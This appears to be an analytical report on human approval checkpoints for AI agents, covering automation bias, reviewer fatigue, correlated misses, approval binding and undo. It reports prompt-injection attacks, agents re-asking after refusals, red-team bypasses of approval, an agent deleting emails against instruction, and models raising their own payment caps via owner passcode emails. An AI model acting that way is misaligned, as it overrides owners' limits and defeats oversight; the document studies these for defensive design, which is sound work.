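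### Deferring to the agent's proposal

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, say both happen because an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

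An approval prompt makes errors of commission easy, because the agent has already written the tool call and the person only has to agree. Deferring to the software is safe when a browser's malware warning recommends stopping, but it leads to approval when an agent recommends going ahead. High compliance with browser warnings therefore doesn't predict a high catch rate for approval prompts.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much wrong advice sways experts. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and with each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

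| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. A fair measure would compare wrong advice with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

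A smaller study from July 2026 does have that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, the readers did better than they had alone. But for cancers the tool had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, apparently because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. An approval request with no warning may have the same effect.

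Advice from a language model can mislead people in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

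Using the advice was voluntary, and about 70% of these physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the physicians remained vulnerable after it.

### Why AI can still improve screening

Other trials are more encouraging. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors in real consultations were copying a chatbot's assessments, and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without its output.

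Neither result contradicts the experiments with wrong advice, because a screening trial measures how people perform across all cases, and the AI is presumably helpful in most of them. If a system were wrong 5% of the time, Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists would be right in about 77% of cases overall (0.95 × 79.7% + 0.05 × 19.8%). But an attacker chooses the cases in which the system is wrong. When an injected instruction has produced the proposal, the advice is always wrong, so the relevant figure is the 19.8% in the right-hand column of the table.

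A radiologist also has the mammogram as independent evidence, but the finance manager may have only the agent's description of the proposed action. If the agent writes that description after reading the attacker's email, the attacker can influence both the action and the argument for approving it.

To counter automation bias, the software could get the person's judgement before showing the agent's proposal. For example, a payments clerk could look up the supplier's account number and type it in, and the software could compare it with the number in the agent's request. Someone who only has to confirm a number already on the screen is more likely to accept it. The nearest evidence that this would help is the 71% that readers achieved on their own, but it comes from a small study of a different task. The method also takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save, so it makes sense mainly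 for large payments and other rare, serious actions.

Asking the agent to explain itself is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### When the reviewer can't tell

Some people approve a harmful request because they don't know enough to recognize the harm. They may lack a skill, such as reading shell commands, or a relevant fact. For example, if the screen shows only the file name report.csv, even a skilled reviewer can't tell from the screen that the file contains raw invoice rows.

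The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that missing information is a major reason people approve malicious requests. Volunteers who saw the tool call, the user's restriction and the log missed about two fifths fewer malicious requests than those who saw only a short description. Neither rarity nor a long run of prompts can explain most of the misses, because malicious requests were common and each volunteer judged only twelve requests.

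Those facts have to be on the main screen. In the browser study, people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Chrome named the specific error in the warning itself, and click-through rates varied considerably by error. Firefox named it only in a later dialog, where the type of error had little effect on what people did.

Expertise helps when it relates to the decision being made. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still went wrong in over half of those cases. General technical skill is a poor substitute. Linux users, who probably know more about computers than most, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so technical skill doesn't reliably make people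 more or less careful. An accountant who knows the supplier may review a payment better than the engineer who built the agent.

### Finding the cause and choosing the remedy

A company can use planted requests to find out which cause matters most for its own staff:

- **Habituation:** compare refusals at the start and end of a day, with the planted requests at random times.
- **Rarity:** plant more requests for some reviewers than for others, and compare their catch rates.
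- **Automation bias:** have some reviewers state what should happen before they see the agent's proposal.
- **Lack of knowledge:** give a fresh reviewer a short set of requests, half of them harmful, with unlimited time. Whatever they still miss, they probably can't recognise from what the screen shows.

Anthropic's test can't separate the causes in this way because it didn't vary how common dangerous commands were, what the testers saw or when they had to decide. Its early catch rate was about 17%, so the other three causes could have had a large effect. Yan's participants caught far more. They judged at most 18 requests, in plain English, and harmful ones were common, so at least three of the causes were weaker.

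Where the company has no such data, it is best to start by cutting harmless prompts, because this both reduces habituation and makes attacks less rare among the requests that remain. Suppose software approves the finance manager's routine messages to established recipients and leaves her one decision a day, or about 250 a year. If the attack is still among them, it makes up 0.4% of the requests she sees, up from 0.02%. Planting one harmful request a fortnight would raise the harmful share to about 10%; at the old volume, that would take more than two a day. She would also have time to read the evidence for each request.

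The gain is lost if the software approves the attack itself, as a list of trusted recipients might with the forwarded invoices.

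## Do several checkpoints protect more than one?

A company that doesn't trust one approval can require two. This raises the path count from 1 to 2, but the second reviewer adds protection only by refusing attacks that the first approved.

The simplest model gives each checkpoint a catch rate *d* and treats the checkpoints as independent, so that a miss at one makes a miss at the next neither more nor less likely. An attack has to get past every checkpoint, so the miss rates multiply:

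chance that the attack passes = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and missed 86.4%. Two independent checkpoints with the same catch rate would both miss 0.864 × 0.864, or about 75%, of dangerous commands, so together they would catch about 25%. The table also covers the testers' catch rate after fifty or more prompts (about 5%) and the 75.8% that Hossain's volunteers reached with the best approval screen.

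| Independent checkpoints | Each catches 5% | Each catches 13.6% | Each catches 75.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.6% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 94% |
| 3 | 14% | 36% | 99% |
| Number needed to catch 89% | 44 | 16 | 2 |

The last row uses 89% because Anthropic's classifier blocked that share of the commands the testers saw. Requiring 16 approvals for a payment would be impractical, and 44 even more so. One reviewer at 75.8% protects about as well as ten at 13.6%, so a company with a weak checkpoint will usually gain more by improving it than by adding another like it.

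### Misses tend to coincide

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that designers can rarely justify assuming that failures are independent. Much of their evidence comes from software, where engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. In experiments, the failures were strongly correlated. Combining versions still made systems much more reliable on average, but the improvement was much smaller than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Any influence the versions share, even receiving the same inputs, makes them more likely to fail together.

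Two people who approve the same request also share an input. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are well disguised, and each reviewer catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each then catches 50% overall, and the simple model predicts 75% for the pair. The pair really catches 99% of the crude attacks and 19% of the disguised ones, which averages 59%. For two reviewers with the same strengths and weaknesses, the general rule is:

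chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across attacks

In the example this is 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.41. An attacker who understands this will send only disguised attacks, and the pair will catch 19% of them. The problem is worse if both reviewers rely on the agent's description of the request, because an attacker who influences that description can deceive both at once.

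Asking the same person twice makes the checkpoints dependent in another way. If about one tester in seven (13.6%) read every prompt and the rest read none, asking one person twice would catch 13.6% of attacks on average, the same as asking once, while asking two people chosen at random would catch 25%.

Safety analysts for nuclear plants have a standard correction for dependence, from a 1983 method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce its five equations to one:

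chance of a miss, given that the previous check missed = a + (1 − a) × k

Here *k* is the reviewer's miss rate without dependence, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table applies THERP's five levels to a pair of weak reviewers and a pair of strong ones.

| Dependence | *a* | Caught by two who each catch 13.6% | Caught by two who each catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25.4% | 99.75% |
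| Low | 0.05 | 24.8% | 99.5% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 23.7% | 99.1% |
| High | 0.5 | 19.5% | 97.4% |
| Complete | 1 | 13.6% | 95.0% |

Dependence reduces the share of attacks the weak pair stops by only a few percentage points, because the extra reviewer adds little. With high dependence, the strong pair lets through about 2.6% of attacks instead of 0.25%, roughly ten times as many.

THERP's values for *a* never had a documented basis, and its handbook advised revising them. Yang and Park estimated *a* for eight pairs of actions by students starting up a simulated reactor, and got values from about 0.2 to 1. The two pairs that matched on all six features examined, such as the type of task and the area of the screen, both had a value of 1. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 students and one or two double failures, so this is only weak evidence that similar decisions fail together.

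Anthropic's counts allow a better estimate, for a person and a classifier judging the same commands. Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). People and classifiers therefore tended to miss the same commands, even though they judge them in very different ways. By the formula above, *a* is about 0.62, though with six catches it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Together, person and classifier caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 90.5% if their misses were independent.

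Two checkpoints can also do better than independent ones if each catches what the other tends to miss. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Suppose half of the attacks on a company change a real supplier's account number, and half are invoices from a registered supplier for goods nobody ordered. A clerk who checks account numbers against the supplier register catches the changed accounts, and a manager who knows what her team ordered catches the false invoices. Each catches half of the attacks, and together they catch all of them.

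### When another prompt lowers protection

The simple model also assumes that adding a checkpoint doesn't change the catch rates of existing ones. Suppose the finance manager's agent asks her only before it sends a file outside the company. She gets a few requests a day and catches 17% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. Her company then makes the agent ask before every file search as well. An attack that starts with an email must now get past two informed decisions to leak a contract, but she answers more than fifty prompts a day and her catch rate drops to 5%, as the testers' did. Two checkpoints at 5% catch 9.8% of attacks, down from 17% with one, even though the path count has doubled.

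A second checkpoint helps only if both catch rates stay above 1 − √(1 − d), where *d* is the catch rate of the original single checkpoint. For the manager, this threshold is 8.9%. If she caught only 5% at each checkpoint, she would need four to match the original one, and the extra prompts would tire her further. The testers' rates only illustrate the mechanism here.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this trade-off. Its simulated reviewer catches everything up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. The test set contains 125 coding actions, about two thirds of which are risky enough to need approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sends 64% of the actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% through. With a capacity of 50,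 the safest policy sends 72% of the actions. The paper acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulation also unrealistically assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes until it exceeds its capacity.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, a guard that refers about 88% of routine actions to the simulated reviewer generates 44 requests, which exceeds the reviewer's capacity of 25, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. With one that refers about 26%, the reviewer receives 13 requests and the attack fails.

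### Asking again after a refusal

An agent that is following an injected instruction may respond to a refusal by asking again, perhaps in different words or with a different tool. If refusals carry no consequence, the attacker needs one approval and the reviewer has to catch every request. Over *m* requests:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − dᵐ

A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful requests would do better than any group of reviewers in the agent studies. But the chance of catching 20 in a row is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes that the reviewer judges each request independently. A real person might become suspicious after refusing a few requests, or might give in.

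An attacker can also send the same email to 20 managers and needs only one to approve. A company can create the same problem by letting either of two people release a payment, because the attack then fails only if both refuse. If each independently catches 95% of attacks, 9.8% get through, compared with 5% with one approver and 0.25% if both must approve. Adding a second approver can therefore make payments safer or less safe, depending on whether the software requires both approvals.

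Requiring both approvals also helps against repeated requests if the two are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 requests passes both reviewers is then about 5%, compared with 41% under THERP's high dependence.

The other remedy is a limit on requests after refusals. If one refusal ends the attempt, a reviewer who catches 95% of attacks lets 5% through. That rises to 9.8% if the agent may ask twice and 14.3% if it may ask three times. In a November 2026 simulation with an assumed reviewer, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found that repeated requests eventually got past human review when it was the only barrier, and that automatic refusal after a set number of requests made severe actions rarer. A limit can't make up for a poor reviewer, because at a catch rate of 13.6%, 86% of attacks succeed on the first request.

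Limits also interrupt legitimate work. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, so if every refusal ended the session, about 78% of sessions with 50 prompts would be cut short, compared with 14% of sessions with five. For an agent that asks often, it is more practical for the software to block only the refused kind of action to that destination and let the rest of the task continue. The block has to apply however the request is worded. It should also outlast the session and cover other employees' agents, since the attacker can send another email tomorrow or to someone else.

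What a system does after repeated blocks also matters. Claude Code returns to manual approval, which keeps the work moving but passes the decision to a person who may say yes.

### Second nurses and second pilots

Hospitals have relied on a second check for decades, especially for children's medication. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

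The study distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other. For example, a check is primed if a nurse reads out the dose she calculated and her colleague agrees. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 231.

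| Hospital policy | Doses | Doses with a double-check | Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 3,563 | 3,332 | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 1,577 | 416 | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

Double-checks required by policy had no clear effect on errors or their potential severity. Nearly all of these checks were primed, and only 36 were independent, too few to judge whether independence would have helped. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check. Those nurses may have checked because something looked wrong, which would make the check more useful, or they may have been more careful in general. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

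Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. For most of the studies, we therefore can't tell whether the second check was ineffective or never really took place. Hospital records don't resolve this, because a documented check wasn't necessarily independent, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out.

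Approval software can easily prime people in the same way. When a treasurer opens a payment request, the agent's summary and the green tick beside the clerk's name both suggest an answer before she has reviewed the request herself.

Experiments on monitoring automation show that a second person can add little protection. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that an automated aid failed to report, and just as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the participants were 144 students who flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid did not report six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right.

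On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between crews and individuals. If each partner in a crew had independently followed wrong instructions at about that rate, and either could have stopped the other, crews would have followed fewer than two. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the study should have detected a gap that large. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Training about these specific errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it didn't reduce missed events.

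In these crews, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through a sheet of multiplication problems and shared responsibility for monitoring. The pilot didn't need the co-pilot's agreement to act, so the crews don't count as two checkpoints in the path count. The co-pilot was more like a colleague copied in on an approval request than a second person who must approve a payment before it is released.

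Knowing that someone else is also watching can make people check less. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only their team's performance to be evaluated cross-checked less and individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person. An approver should therefore be more useful if she knows the company will score her own decisions than if she expects only her team to be scored.

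### What to record beside the count

Two companies can both report two informed decisions on the path to a false payment and have very different protection.

| | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The manager who wants the invoice paid, then her deputy | A payments clerk, then a treasurer, each scored separately |
| From what information | Both read the agent's summary, and the deputy sees the manager's answer | The clerk looks up the account number in the supplier register; the treasurer checks the order and doesn't see the clerk's answer |
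| After a refusal | The agent may ask again | The software blocks payments to that account until someone investigates |

Reports should give these three facts alongside the number of checkpoints. When they say who decides, they should also state whether that person benefits from approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating approvers from people who gain from the agent's output, since those people have a reason not to intervene. It also suggests rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue. Rotation can also help against repeated requests, but only if a refusal stays in force when the reviewer changes, so that the agent can't get a new decision by asking the next one.

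A company can measure the dependence directly by sending the same planted requests to both reviewers and counting how often both approve one. If the reviewers are good, this takes many tests. If each independently misses 10% of planted requests, both will miss the same one only once in a hundred on average, so a few dozen tests can't distinguish independence from moderate dependence.

Without that measurement, the company can still work out a range for the pair's catch rate. If a refusal by either reviewer ends the attempt, the pair's rate is at least the better reviewer's rate and at most the sum of the two. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% would together catch between 13.6% and 27.2%. This range holds only if the individual rates were measured with both reviewers in place, because each may check less carefully when the other is there.

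## What must a checkpoint do before it should count?

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent a year testing deployed agents. According to its June 2026 report, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the team exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other failure. In several tests, it stole data or moved on to other systems with no human action after someone started the agent. Those attacks have a path count of 0, even if the product had approval features.

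Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but gives no rate, so a company can't work out how likely its own approval step is to fail. It does have good reason to inspect the step before counting it. A checkpoint should count as an informed decision only if it meets six conditions:

1. Fixed code triggers the request. If the model decides when to ask, an injected instruction can talk it out of asking.
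2. The screen displays the actual tool call. A hijacked agent may describe the call wrongly.
3. The approval is valid only for the action shown. Otherwise the agent can spend it on something else.
4. A person gives the approval, through a channel the agent can't operate.
5. That person has the knowledge, time and authority to refuse. Without them, the answer is always yes.
6. The person can see what several steps add up to. Each step may look harmless alone.

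Microsoft recommends the first two. It also recommends splitting compound actions before approval and requiring stricter approval for actions that are more damaging or harder to reverse. No single source lists all six.

### Fixed code has to ask

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her real inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

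No attacker was involved. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, and that the agent lost Yue's instruction when it ran on her real inbox. The agent later acknowledged breaking the instruction, replying "I violated it", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The account rests on Yue's own posts, but it fits a simple explanation, which is that her rule was a sentence in the model's input and nothing outside the model enforced it.

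The path count for deletion was therefore 0 throughout those weeks of good behaviour. A trial can't reveal this unless it happens to include the conditions under which the model forgets, and an attacker would look for those conditions. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) had already called confirmation prompts of this kind "probabilistic and fragile".

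Ordinary software that pauses every call to the delete tool would have stopped for Yue's approval at the first email, however long her inbox was. Such rules are crude because they treat deleting an old newsletter the same as deleting a signed contract. They can be made to depend on the recipient, amount or number of items, as long as the software reads those values from the call itself. They also have to cover every tool that can produce the same effect. A rule that gates only the "send" tool would have missed EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image.

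### The screen and the approval have to match the action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared two approval screens, using 15 current language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the screen showed the agent's own description. When it showed a card that separate software had built from the tool call, they caught 98% but also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

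No people took part, and people would probably gain less. Hossain's volunteers caught only about 12 percentage points more when they saw the exact tool call. A model reads every field on a card, but a tired manager may not. Even the most careful manager, though, can't tell that a description is false if the screen shows nothing else.

The approval must then apply only to what the person saw. European rules already require this for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code they enter is linked to both, so changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues built a similar safeguard for agents. A gateway on a separate machine turns the tool call into a standard record and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes. The user's phone signs the digest, and the gateway runs only the stored call, once, before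 the approval expires.

In scripted trials, an approval that wasn't tied to a particular call could always be used for a different one. The gateway prevented this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten existing agent runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls. They could assess eight on this point, and in four of those the action could still change after approval.

"Always allow" fails this condition by design. An endorsement can meet it, but only for the exact text on the screen. If the email changes, or the agent opens an attachment the user didn't see, the software should treat the new material as untrusted.

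### The agent must not be able to answer for the person

An approval that arrives through the user's account may not come from the user. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Circle's Agent Wallets, which let an agent make payments in a digital currency up to a cap set by the owner. Raising the cap requires a passcode that Circle emails to the owner. The agent could read that mailbox, as many personal agents can. Ten models each did every task 20 times.

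| Task | Attacker's emails | Models that raised their own cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices that together exceed the daily cap | None | 9 of 10 |
| The same | Encourage the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Impersonate the user and request a payment | 5 of 10, and these also paid the attacker |

In the task without an attacker, only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise the cap; it paid invoices up to the cap and reported the rest. Some of the other models raised the cap only rarely, and more capable models weren't consistently better. An owner could watch an agent stay within the cap for weeks and still have no checkpoint. Circle has since warned users not to give an agent access to the mailbox that receives the passcodes.

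Breckenridge and colleagues then ask what would make human approval "inalienable", meaning that the agent can't remove it. Their model has three parties: a person, a service such as a bank that carries out the action, and the platform on which the agent runs. They assume the worst, that the agent fully controls the platform. A protocol must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the person approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
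- Approval-binding: if the service accepts a proof of approval for an action, the person was shown that action and approved it.

In symbols, approval-binding requires that

Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 implies Approved(m) = 1

where *m* is the action, *π* is the proof, and *vk* is the key with which the service checks proofs. This covers two of the six conditions at once, because the approval has to come from the person and has to be for that action.

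The first result is that no protocol has both properties if everything between the person and the service passes through the platform. The agent sees whatever the person receives, so it can work out what an approving person would send and send that message itself, even as the real person refuses. The service receives the same message either way, so if it accepts genuine approvals, it also accepts forged ones. The proof assumes that the person and the service don't already share a secret.

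Something outside the agent's control is therefore necessary, usually a separate device. The second result is that having such a device isn't enough. It works if and only if it has a protected link on each side:

- Either the device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can tell the device something the agent can't forge.
- Either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

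Codes sent by email or text message don't qualify. Neither does a security key with a button but no screen, because pressing the button proves only that someone agreed, and the agent controls the display that shows what they agreed to. Some hardware wallets with their own screens could qualify, with a suitable app. Breckenridge and colleagues also built a phone app, Countersign, that displays the action, asks for a fingerprint or face scan, and signs with a key that never leaves the phone's secure hardware. It depends on the phone's operating system being intact. Because even the owner can't copy the key, Countersign meets a stronger version of the definition, which requires that a person be unable to hand all approvals to the agent even if they want to.

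In Kodathala's experiments, a second device had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. The two papers differ mainly in what they let the agent reach. An office agent that has only mail and file tools on a vendor's servers probably can't reach the vendor's confirmation page. An agent that can run commands on the computer that shows its confirmation prompts might be able to answer them itself, which makes the case for a separate device much stronger.

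Even a perfect proof of approval doesn't show that the person paid attention. In the formal model, the person's decision is a single bit that comes from outside, and Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave out whether the person read the request before approving it. If Anthropic's testers had used such a device, their 910 approvals of dangerous commands would have produced 910 valid proofs. Those proofs would let an auditor confirm that a person had approved each exact command, which helps in deciding who is responsible, but they wouldn't measure the catch rate.

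### The reviewer has to be able to refuse

A reviewer also needs enough knowledge to recognise the harm and few enough requests to read each one. The software can help by limiting how often an agent may ask. None of the seven runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could assess limited a flood of requests within a run. Their own gateway had limits, but floods still succeeded against it 45% to 60% of the time in tests with a simulated human approver. Microsoft recommends monitoring the frequency of requests, since an unusual rise may be a sign of attack.

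Authority depends partly on rank. A junior clerk who has to explain every refusal to the director who wants the invoice paid will refuse less often than she should. Authority also depends on working controls. Yue had the right to stop her agent, but the messages she sent from her phone didn't stop it. The software should treat a refusal as binding and silence as a refusal.

### Showing what the steps add up to

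A screen can meet every condition so far and still hide the harm in a request like the one in Hossain's experiment, where report.csv held raw invoice rows. Volunteers did best when the screen stated the combined effect of the steps, but someone or something has to work out that effect first.

Hossain and colleagues use a recorder that the agent can't alter. It logs the calls the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores what the agent says about them. Every new file inherits the history of everything that went into it:

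history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ history(input 2) ∪ …

The report therefore carries the label of the raw invoices, even if the agent copied only a total from them. This is deliberately cautious, because losing track of sensitive data would be worse than an unnecessary label. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

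The screen links the stated effect to the logged events but doesn't label it a violation, so the person makes that judgement. Volunteers answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with this screen, compared with 57.1% with a plain prompt and 76.7% with a full log. The difference between the screen and the full log could be due to chance.

In a separate test without people, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of those steps. A human reviewer who sees one call at a time is in a similar position to the monitor without its memory.

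Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions without human review. When it approved everything, two small open models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When it blocked every action labelled "violation" or "unknown", those figures fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Software alone therefore prevented most of the harmful actions on these tasks. The researchers suggest sending people only the "unknown" cases and naming the missing evidence.

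These results depend heavily on a complete record. With partial logging, the monitor caught about 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking the unknowns reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%. Attacks adapted to the monitor cut the catch rate to 75%. A confident but wrong summary could also lead people to approve actions they would have questioned in a plain log, a new risk that Hossain and colleagues recommend testing next.

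Microsoft advises splitting compound actions so that one click doesn't approve several consequential actions. The software can ask about each consequential action separately and still show, each time, what the earlier steps contributed.

### When delay or undo works better

Undo lets people judge an action after seeing its result, whereas an approval prompt requires a judgement beforehand. An emptied calendar is much easier to notice than one wrong line in a prompt. For actions that can really be reversed, undo may well protect better than a reviewer who catches one harmful request in seven, and it takes no one's time when the action was harmless.

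*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. The system must have recorded the full earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted calendar entry can meet all three, but a contract emailed to a stranger can't, because deleting the message doesn't erase what the stranger has read.

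Undo can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they wiped out edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions kept those edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping changes.

A delay is a third option: the software holds the action for some minutes and then lets it go ahead unless someone cancels.

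| | If nobody looks | Can it stop a leak to an outsider? | Cost when the action is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action doesn't run | Yes | A decision every time |
| Delay | The action runs | Only within the waiting time | A wait |
| Undo | The change stays | No | Stored copies, and a risk to later work if someone uses them |

A delay shouldn't add to the path count, because the attack can continue without anyone approving it. Suppose the finance manager looks at one held message in five and catches 17% of the harmful ones she looks at. The delay then stops 3.4% of attacks, compared with 17% if she had to review every message with the same attention before it could proceed. It stops none at night, when she isn't looking. A delay is still a useful extra because it gives an automated alarm or a colleague time to react.

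It is sensible to reserve human approval for actions whose effects can't be repaired. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the current state before any destructive action and requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves beforehand. *Task-State Governance* (2026) argues that an undo screen should mark the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't assume everything can be undone.

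Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of them irreversible, more than half of the 203 tools that do anything beyond reading. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated another 67 as harder to reverse. But agents use some tools far more often than others. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of actions in Anthropic's usage research were irreversible, such as messages to external recipients. Most agents could therefore ask rarely if they asked only before irreversible actions. Email agents are an exception, because much of their work is sending messages to outsiders.

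### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. An ordinary office email agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants may be.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate:

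- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

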